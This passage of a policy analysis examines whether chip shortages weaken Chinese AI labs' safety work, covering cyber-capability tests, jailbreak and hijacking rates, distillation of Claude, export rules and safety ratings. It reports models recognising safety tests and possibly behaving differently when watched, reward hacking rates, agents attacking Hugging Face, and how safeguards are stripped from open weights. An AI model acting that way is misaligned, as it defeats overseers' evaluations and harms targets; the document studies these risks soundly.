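The next test was a joint one. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot had launched K3 as a service and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. Its safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. The testers had switched off the American models' filters in order to measure their full abilities, so this study doesn't compare safeguards between countries. It does compare abilities:

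| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit benchmark, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that gained full control, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a mock company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The mock network had no active defenders, so the result shows that the model could attack a small, badly protected company once it had a way in, but not that it could defeat a well-defended one.

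K3's modest cyber scores aren't evidence of caution either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the training data would have contained few answers to them. If so, Anthropic's safety work would have limited a Chinese model's abilities, at least for a while. The US government has accused Moonshot of this kind of distillation, but this explanation for the cyber scores is a guess.

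### Tests by Chinese institutes

Chinese testers have also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published tests of 15 models used for programming: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

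CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers can't tell which company made the two high-risk models. The totals still reveal something about Alibaba. Only four models did better than "medium", so even if all four were Alibaba's, at least

9 − 4 = 5

of its nine models had a medium or high risk, despite the company's large supply of chips.

In tests included in a November 2025 CAICT report, CAICT and Ant Group also found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to provoke it, though it's hard to tell how bad that was without knowing the usual rate. According to the report, Peking University researchers found that certain harmless-looking prompts made R1 reason without end. A flaw like that ties up accelerators, so a company with full servers would have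 a strong commercial reason to fix it.

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme includes tests of coding models and AI agents. Participation is voluntary, so the models tested may be safer than average.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs broader tests. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined 18 models, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Western developers. It covered seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for each. No model reached a red zone. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks. Newer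 models tended to have lower safety scores for cyberattacks and persuasion.

The laboratory updated its work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models. Eight came from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba, and the other five were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. The update used 32 simulated environments for cyberattacks. On standard hacking exercises, models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Five months later K3 completed a 32-step attack, so such findings go out of date quickly.

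The Shanghai reports show that a Chinese institute can test American and Chinese models for severe risks. They provide less evidence about any one lab's safety work, because the zones combine a model's abilities with its tendency to use them.

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, tracks models from 15 developers. Its report for the third quarter of 2025, summarised in its *10 key insights*, found that only 40% of models scored above 80 on a test of resistance to 31 jailbreak methods. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. These figures cover American and European models as well as Chinese ones. By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control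 had stagnated.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, so their results may not show how they behave in ordinary use. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave several models a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional situation threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 showed "evaluation awareness" in 60% of cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

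It isn't entirely clear what the percentages measure. The Next Web describes them as the share of cases in which the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the announcement of a talk on the findings, describes 60% only as the share of test instances in which K2.6 showed awareness. The difference matters because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

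Suppose the worse case is true, and a model always behaves well once it recognises a test. Then only the other runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If a model gets through 100 runs without misbehaving, and n of those runs are informative, the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Model | Informative runs out of 100 | Failure rate the tests can't rule out |
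|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83 | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 61 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40 | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | about 20 | 14% |

Clean results would therefore be least reassuring for Claude, and the apparent American lead on tests of deception or loss of control could partly be an illusion. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, because V4 Pro's written reasoning identified the scenario as fictional but the model didn't consistently act on that, so the score isn't a sign of better safety work.

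Bad results are harder to attribute to a model recognizing that it is being tested. A model that answers 94% of malicious requests is not concealing safer behavior from the testers. Recognition could still make some failures look worse than they are, because a model that identifies a task as a standard hacking exercise may treat it as harmless and help. This might partly explain why GLM-5.2 was willing to build exploits, and refusals may be more common in real attacks, though nobody has shown this.

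### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government had already directed CAISI to study Chinese models in its AI Action Plan. The department has a reason to publicise results that make Chinese models look bad. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI describes its methods in enough detail for others to check much of the work.

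Politics can also delay results. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that indecisive leadership then held up the results in the Commerce Department for months.

*Red Lines*, published by the think tank CNAS in June 2026, assesses models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu as threats to American national security. CNAS argues that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do, whether or not American ones can do more. The report considers censorship, espionage and economic dependence as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and attributes the most significant risks to China's political system. It is of limited use for judging how carefully a lab tests its models, because a model could pass every safety test and still worry CNAS as a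 tool of the Chinese state.

CNAS also repeats the figure that DeepSeek agents are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. By June 2026 that result was nine months old and came from a model released before V4. CNAS itself complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late, and asked for future ones within 72 hours of a release.

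Chinese testers have interests too. CAICT works with an industry alliance and shields most companies from embarrassment by withholding their names, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models. Agreement between American and Chinese testers is therefore more convincing than any single study. CAISI found that American safeguards were stronger than Chinese ones, and Beijing-based Concordia AI found that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models consistently resisted jailbreaks. Together, these findings support a gap between Chinese labs and those two companies, but not between Chinese labs and American companies in general.

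### What a weak safeguard can mean

A common jailbreak defeated nearly all of R1-0528's refusals. The obvious explanation for such a weak safeguard is that its developer did little safety training.

Alternatively, the lab may have chosen to make its model refuse less. Refusals annoy customers, and Chinese rules penalise models that refuse too many legitimate questions. GLM-5.2's results look more like a choice, or a blind spot, than general neglect, because Zhipu had trained the model to refuse openly criminal requests and to resist hijacking, which customers would certainly care about.

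A lab that publishes its weights might also choose to spend little on refusals because, as CAISI (2026) notes, users can remove them. But Concordia AI found open-weight and closed models about equally safe, except on biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

A weakness can also come from faulty training data. Liu and colleagues found that models could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of the data was misaligned. A lab could test a model thoroughly, miss this contamination, and release one that looks carelessly made.

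A shortage of compute is a poor explanation for missing a weakness as large as R1-0528's. It would cost about $28 to give a model each of CAISI's 30 cyber requests once without a jailbreak and once with each of 30 jailbreaks, at a guessed 2,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens.

Fixing a weakness takes more computing power than finding it, because the lab has to retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other things. A shortage of chips could therefore lead a lab to release a model with a weakness it knew about. Outside testers can't tell from their results whether the lab knew about the weakness or never looked for it.

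### Whether the results point to scarcity

If a shortage of chips weakened safeguards, the Chinese labs with the least compute should generally have the weakest ones. None of these studies observed how much compute a lab had or how the lab used it, so the comparison below relies on the rough estimates of each lab's access to compute given earlier. The comparison also uses Neo Research's test of one three-year-old public jailbreak and the trends in Concordia AI's risk index for the year to autumn 2025.

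| Lab | Compute | Safeguard and risk results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Apparently short of training chips, and on the US blacklist | GLM-5.2 tougher than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested |
| DeepSeek | Apparently thousands of Blackwells for V4 | V4 Pro gave in to the old jailbreak; risk index rose, then fell |
| Moonshot | Short of inference chips in summer 2026 | K2.6 resisted the old jailbreak; K3 attempted cyberattacks |
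| MiniMax | Few chips of any kind by American standards | Risk index rose, then fell |
| Alibaba | Among the largest supplies in China | Qwen3.6-Max resisted the old jailbreak; risk index rose, then fell |
| Tencent | Among the largest supplies in China | Hunyuan's biological risk rose steeply |

The tests don't consistently show safer models from labs with better access to chips. Zhipu did better than DeepSeek, which probably had better chips, and MiniMax's risk index fell while one of Tencent's rose. Concordia AI also found a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for Grok, whose American developer, xAI, can legally buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. The evidence is thin because different testers examined different models at different times, and a risk index can rise simply because a model becomes more capable. A strong effect of chip scarcity would probably still be visible, though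 a moderate one could be missed.

A shortage of compute might also affect which safety weaknesses a model has. A lab short of compute would probably keep the training that teaches a model to refuse openly harmful questions, which takes little compute, and cut back on safety training for long agent tasks, where each example takes far more tokens. GLM-5.2 fits this prediction, since it refused most malicious questions and none of the exploit tasks. But the tests required by law also consist of questions and answers, so a lab that did only what the law required would produce the same pattern however many chips it had. Testers could separate the two explanations by checking whether Zhipu's safety work on agents changes when its supply of compute changes but the law and its product stay the same.

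## Cases in which a shortage may have changed a release

A chip shortage could make AI less safe even if labs test every model as thoroughly as before. A shortage might lead a lab to publish weights it can never recall, to launch late or to fewer customers, or to copy a stronger model without copying its safeguards. The table rates the main cases, including Chinese government rules that may soon affect open releases.

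| Case | Evidence that chips were the reason | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, 2026 | Weak: it was short of chips, but it published weights before that too | Inferred: users can remove the safeguards |
| Alibaba keeps some models closed | None: Alibaba complained of a shortage too | Inferred: it keeps control of those models |
| DeepSeek's successor to R1 is late, 2025 | Fair: unnamed sources blame Huawei's chips, among other things | None shown |
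| DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot limit new customers, 2025–26 | Strong: demand exceeded what they could serve | None shown |
| Three labs allegedly distil Claude, before February 2026 | Weak: a plausible motive | Inferred from how distillation works |
| Beijing drafts limits on model exports, October 2026 | None: officials cite misuse and human control | Inferred: labs may rush releases or keep models closed |

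### Why a lab with full servers might publish its weights

A chip shortage can reduce the sales a lab loses by publishing a model's weights. As an invented example, suppose 100 customers want a lab's model and the lab has enough chips to serve 60. If it keeps the model closed, it sells to 60 and the rest wait. If it publishes the weights and other companies take a third of the demand, about 67 customers still want the lab's own service, so it still sells to 60. A lab with enough chips for all 100 would lose about 33 customers by publishing.

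Publishing also lets a Chinese model run on chips its developer can't buy. Zhipu, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own models, which should make it easier for other companies to serve them.

Releasing a model's weights makes it less safe because the lab loses control of it. Anyone with the weights can train the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or find the internal signal that accompanies a refusal and cancel it. A thousand examples of 2,000 tokens each total 2 million tokens, one sixteen-millionth of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4. A model as large as Kimi K3 won't run on a home computer, but people can rent servers, and one person who removes the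 safeguards can share the altered model with everyone else.

Open weights can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a closed American model refused to help with the defence, and the defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, as Graylin and colleagues recount.

### Other reasons for open weights

Kimi K3 is the best case for the shortage argument, because Moonshot published its weights the same summer it put new subscribers on a waiting list. But Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, so the waiting list can't explain a policy that was a year old. An earlier shortage might have contributed to it.

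*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers at Chinese labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad and build a community of developers. Competition also encourages open releases. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after rivals had succeeded with open ones. The strategy has won users. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

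Companies with a lot of compute also publish weights. Meinhardt and colleagues list Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance alongside the start-ups. By March 2026, other people had adapted Alibaba's Qwen models into more than 100,000 versions, the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face. If a shortage of inference chips were the main reason for publishing weights, these large companies should publish much less than the start-ups do.

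That figure comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or "adaptation to necessity". The Chinese government wants companies throughout the economy to use AI and to depend less on foreign technology, and open models serve both aims, so it would probably have supported them even if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China.

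The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin in July 2026 that the government wasn't pressing them to close their weights, and that Alibaba's decision to keep certain models closed was a business choice. This is a convenient answer to give a foreign visitor, but it is consistent with how the labs earn money. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly earn their revenue by running models for customers abroad. A company that publishes its best model lets foreign cloud providers compete for those customers.

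Alibaba's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the shortage argument. If daily demand took up most of its chips, as Lin Junyang complained, Alibaba had good reason to let others run its models. It still kept some models to itself, presumably because it wanted the income or customers for its cloud business.

DeepSeek is under less pressure to choose. According to Graylin, the company is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep publishing weights. It cut its prices by up to 60% in September 2026, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, on the page *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) (roughly, "DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open release and authorisation for overseas use"). A lab whose servers were full would be more likely to raise its prices. DeepSeek may have made its models cheaper to run or obtained more chips since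 its earlier releases, so the price cut is weak evidence about whether a shortage affected them. But the company seems willing to keep publishing weights even without a shortage.

A shortage may have more influence on which models a lab can publish. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have less compute and concentrate on one flagship, while Alibaba can maintain many models of different sizes. Alibaba can therefore publish smaller models and keep its strongest closed. A start-up that wants the benefits of openness has little to publish except its most capable model, which is the one most likely to help an attacker.

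### Beijing's plans to control model exports

Chinese labs may not remain free to make this choice. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that in early July 2026, Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models and had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The plans seemed to contradict what lab leaders told Graylin later that month. He suggested that the labs might not know about the plans, officials might disagree with each other, or the limits might be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

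The draft that followed on 16 October supports the last explanation. China's commerce and science ministries proposed to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the weights and other core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

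- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The condition on size matters most for labs short of compute. They often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Kimi K2.5, for instance, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model twice as large, trained on 32 trillion tokens, would need

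6 × 64 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would need a licence because of its size. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, while four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold.

The draft would still allow many open releases. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government plans automatic licences for open-source exports. Letting foreigners use a model through a website or programming interface would not require a licence, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

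Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) (roughly, "Revision of the technology export catalogue, part one") that this duty applies now, although the promised automatic licences do not exist yet. According to a social media account linked to state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, so it took them at most six days. The details that ChinaTalk lists from the form include the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy, but not safety test results.

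A ministry spokesperson said the draft was meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. The official reasons for the draft do not include US chip controls. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules for large models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

The draft could still affect safety. ChinaTalk points out that labs have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final, because models that are already public are exempt. A lab with a nearly finished 2.4-trillion-parameter model might skip two more weeks of testing rather than risk having to apply for a licence. The top-ten condition also creates an odd incentive, since a model could need a licence because it ranks among the safest, though most such models would probably need one for other reasons.

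Other parts of the draft might encourage testing. It would ban the export of certain technologies for generating malicious code and require licences for some that find software vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). If officials apply these controls to general-purpose models, a lab will have to measure its model's cyber abilities to know whether it may publish the weights. That would give Chinese labs a legal reason to do some testing for severe risks, which the domestic content rules don't give them. Akin cautions that the scope of the controlled technologies is still unsettled.

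If Beijing refused licences for weights, it would also push labs towards serving foreign customers from their own machines, which would keep the labs' safeguards and monitoring in place. Labs short of inference chips would suffer most, since they could no longer rely on foreign companies to run their newest models. The US rule on remote access would make it harder for them to rent chips abroad.

### DeepSeek's late successor to R1

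The best-known delay was to DeepSeek's planned successor to R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers at its offices. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and used the Ascends for inference. As a result, it missed a launch planned for May.

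According to the newspaper, its sources had direct knowledge of the problem, and their account fits what is known about training on Ascends. But they also mentioned slow data labelling, and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was reportedly dissatisfied with the model's progress. Chips were therefore probably one of several causes. Both the American controls and Beijing's preference for Chinese hardware contributed to the shortage.

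A delay of this kind doesn't give safety testers more time, because a failed training run doesn't produce a model to test. Testers need time between the end of training and the launch. The delay may even shorten that period, since a company that is months late will be in a hurry once the model works.

DeepSeek published a safety report four months after the missed launch, but it covered R1, the older model. Nothing connects the delay to that report or to the severe-risk tests that DeepSeek reportedly ran.

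Such delays may become less common as Chinese hardware improves. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, according to Paul Triolo's part of the report by Graylin and colleagues. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep pre-training their flagship models on Nvidia chips for now, and to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Chinese chips first. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning include safety training, so engineers may soon have to get it working on unfamiliar chips.

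### Limits on new customers

The connection with chips is much clearer when a lab limits its service. In February 2025, after R1 had made it famous, DeepSeek stopped developers from adding money to their accounts for nearly three weeks because its servers were short of capacity. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level, also because its computing resources were strained. Moonshot introduced a waiting list for Kimi K3 that summer. These limits show that the labs had too few chips for their customers, but export controls may not have been the only reason, since a surge in popularity can overwhelm any company.

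None of these limits gave testers extra time before a launch, because each came after the model was in use. A limited launch can still make a model safer if the developer watches the first users closely and fixes problems before admitting more. A waiting list can do this only by accident, since it admits people in the order they joined rather than by how much the lab trusts them. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights within days of the launch, after which people could get the model elsewhere.

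Full servers do make testing more expensive. Another headline on the Yicai page, from 20 October 2026, says that DeepSeek earns $38 an hour from each card, or accelerator. Earlier, a full round of automated severe-risk tests came to about 20,000 H100-hours, which would cost $50,000 at rental prices. If the tests displaced paying customers and the card were comparable to an H100, the lab would instead lose

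20,000 × $38 = $760,000 in revenue.

A manager might hesitate to approve that in the week of a launch. But customers don't fill the servers all day. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for a typical day on which it used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight H800s in each. Outside the peak it therefore had

(278 − 226.75) × 8 × 24 = 9,840 chip-hours a day

that customers didn't need, enough to finish the tests in about two days. DeepSeek used the quiet hours for research and training. The tests would have displaced some of that work, but no customers.

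### How distillation saves compute

To learn a hard skill by itself, a model has to attempt each task many times, and every attempt, including the failures, uses the lab's chips. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, one correct solution takes 50 attempts on average. If the lab instead gets solutions from another developer's stronger model that succeeds 80% of the time, each one takes an average of 1.25 attempts, which run on that developer's chips. The lab still needs its own chips to train on the solutions, but not to generate them.

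On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude on an "industrial scale". Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Lab | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
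| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, marking other answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agent coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic based the accusation on internet addresses, account data and similar evidence. It said the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

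During the review of DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper, its researchers responded to a similar charge about OpenAI. They said that they had not trained R1 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although text from the internet might have included some OpenAI output. They said this before Anthropic made its accusation, and they did not address Claude.

A shortage of chips gives a lab a good motive for distillation. The three accused labs do not include Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, which have the most compute, and MiniMax, which seems to have few chips, accounts for most of the exchanges. But distillation would also save money for a lab with plenty of chips. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently wanted to catch up with the newest model, and it probably would have wanted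 to however many chips it had.

Anthropic also uses the accusation to argue for stricter chip controls. It says that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, and that controls therefore limit copying as well as ordinary training. If so, a moderate shortage might encourage distillation while a severe one would restrict it, so it is hard to predict how much copying stricter controls would cause or prevent.

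### Whether safeguards survive the copying

Anthropic says that models trained on Claude's answers are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it reports no test of this in its post. The claim is plausible for some safeguards. Claude's filters run separately on Anthropic's servers, so a lab that collects Claude's answers doesn't get the filters. Claude's refusals appear in the collected data only if the lab asks for something harmful, which it rarely does if it wants help with programming.

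Distillation might also weaken refusals the copying model had already learned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make chat models more willing to answer harmful requests. The Chinese labs could repair this with more safety training afterwards, but how much they did is unknown.

If Anthropic's filters kept advanced cyber advice out of the answers copied from Claude, the new model may be less able to help an attacker, even if it is willing to. This would fit K3's modest cyber scores.

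The amount of alleged copying doesn't closely match outside test results. Moonshot allegedly held more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet Kimi K2.6 resisted an old public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro. One jailbreak is a narrow test, and it's unclear how much of the Claude data went into either model.

A lab can copy safeguards if it wants them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents or party leaders, probably to train its own model to steer away from such subjects. It could have collected refusals to help with weapons in the same way. Ten thousand examples of 2,000 tokens each would cost

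10,000 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $300.

These examples would mostly teach a model to refuse plain questions. Examples of stopping partway through a long agent task would cost more.

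## Comparisons across labs and over time

If a shortage of chips weakens safety work, labs with more compute should generally do more of it, and a lab should do more when its supply grows. Two published ratings of AI companies allow a rough check of the first prediction. Checking the second requires comparing the timing of changes in chip supply with what labs released and reported.

### How the two ratings work

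*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they tell the public, using 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. Two team members scored each question separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the companies could respond before the scores were final.

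Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives a company a point only for a fairly complete answer. DeepSeek gets no point on how it acquires training data because, although it had disclosed that the data for V3 came from web pages and e-books, it hadn't fully described the data it used to turn V3 into R1.

Five of the 100 questions concern risks. One asks whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time. A lab that doesn't publish its results, or publishes them eight months late as DeepSeek did with R1, gets no point however thorough its tests were, while a lab that tests badly could get the point by publishing promptly. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got it.

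The other rating is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblowing. They had evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

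Four of the 37 indicators are the models' benchmark results, and six concern how the company tests for risks. The evidence on testing comes mostly from public documents and a survey, which Zhipu answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F for risk assessment therefore means that a company has shown almost no evidence of testing, though it may have tested in private, as DeepSeek reportedly has.

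### Larger and smaller Chinese companies

The two ratings allow little comparison between the Chinese companies with the most compute (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) and the smaller labs. Neither rating covers ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot or MiniMax, so Alibaba is the only one of the three that can be compared with DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu has no transparency score because it didn't respond to Wan and colleagues.

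The table also includes three developers outside China. The total transparency scores for Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and those for Meta and Mistral from a Stanford University announcement (2025).

| Company | Access to compute | Transparency score, December 2025 | Risk questions met, out of 5 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
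| Alibaba | Among the largest supplies in China | 26 | 0 | D− (0.87) |
| Zhipu | Apparently short of training chips | Not scored | Not scored | D− (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | Apparently thousands of Blackwells for V4 | 32 | 1 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | One of the world's five largest owners of AI chips | 31 | 1 | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | No export limits | 14 | 0 | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | No export limits, but a smaller company | 18 | 0 | F (0.33) |

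Alibaba and Zhipu have practically the same safety score, although Alibaba has far more chips and Zhipu is on the US blacklist. The gap of 0.01 is meaningless. If five experts graded one of the six areas and a single expert raised Zhipu's grade there from D to D+, its overall score would rise by

0.3 ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.01.

Alibaba did better than DeepSeek on safety but worse on transparency, so the two ratings don't agree on which of them is more careful.

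The grades for risk assessment should be the most relevant, but all three Chinese companies got an F. The grades are based on public documents, and all three companies publish almost nothing. The Fs are therefore consistent with compute making no difference, but also with Alibaba testing much more than the others and publishing just as little.

Alibaba's size may still bring some benefits. The experts credited it with safety work by its Qwen team and its security team, and with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. This fits Nathan Labenz's impression that large Chinese companies do more safety work than start-ups, though money and staff could explain the difference as easily as chips. But Alibaba hadn't published a safety framework by June 2026 either.

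### Developers outside China

The top of the safety index fits the shortage explanation well. The three leaders, Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), are all very well supplied with chips. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already reported the gap between these three and everyone else as its first finding.

xAI doesn't fit. It faces no export limits, yet its safety score is lower than Zhipu's and Alibaba's, and it shares the lowest transparency score with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company did get a D− for risk assessment, slightly better than the Chinese labs, because it has published a framework and some test results. Ample compute evidently doesn't guarantee careful practice.

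Meta is a weaker counterexample than it was. In the winter edition it had a D, the same grade as Zhipu and DeepSeek, but by July 2026 it had published a more detailed framework and moved ahead of every Chinese company. However, its transparency score fell from 60 to 31, one point below DeepSeek's. Stanford University notes that part of the drop comes from stricter questions.

Mistral, a French developer, faces none of the controls on China and came last of the nine companies. It has no safety framework, and the institute says its leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI. Mistral is much smaller than the leading American companies, so it may lack the money for enough compute. Its low score is therefore evidence against blaming US export controls in particular, but not against the broader idea that labs short of compute do less safety work.

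Some companies with modest computing bills disclose a great deal. IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest in the index's history, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, was also in the top three. IBM told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, and Writer reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million for its own model. A year's rental of a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek V3 would cost several times as much. AI21 Labs earned credit on three of the five risk questions, and Writer on two.

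All three sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask more questions about a product than users of a free chatbot do. Their models are also weaker than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, so there is less to test. Their example shows that a developer can publish risk results without a huge supply of chips, but not that testing a frontier model for severe risks would be as easy.

Newer tests measure how models behave instead of what companies publish. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack models, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, compromised 94.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. A chip shortage is unlikely to explain Nvidia's result, since Nvidia designs the chips itself.

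Gray Swan also tested for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% of the time. Google, which has more compute than any Chinese lab, had the best model on one test and a poor one on the other. A company's total chip supply seems to be a bad guide to how much safety training it gives a particular model.

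### Safety decisions at labs with plenty of chips

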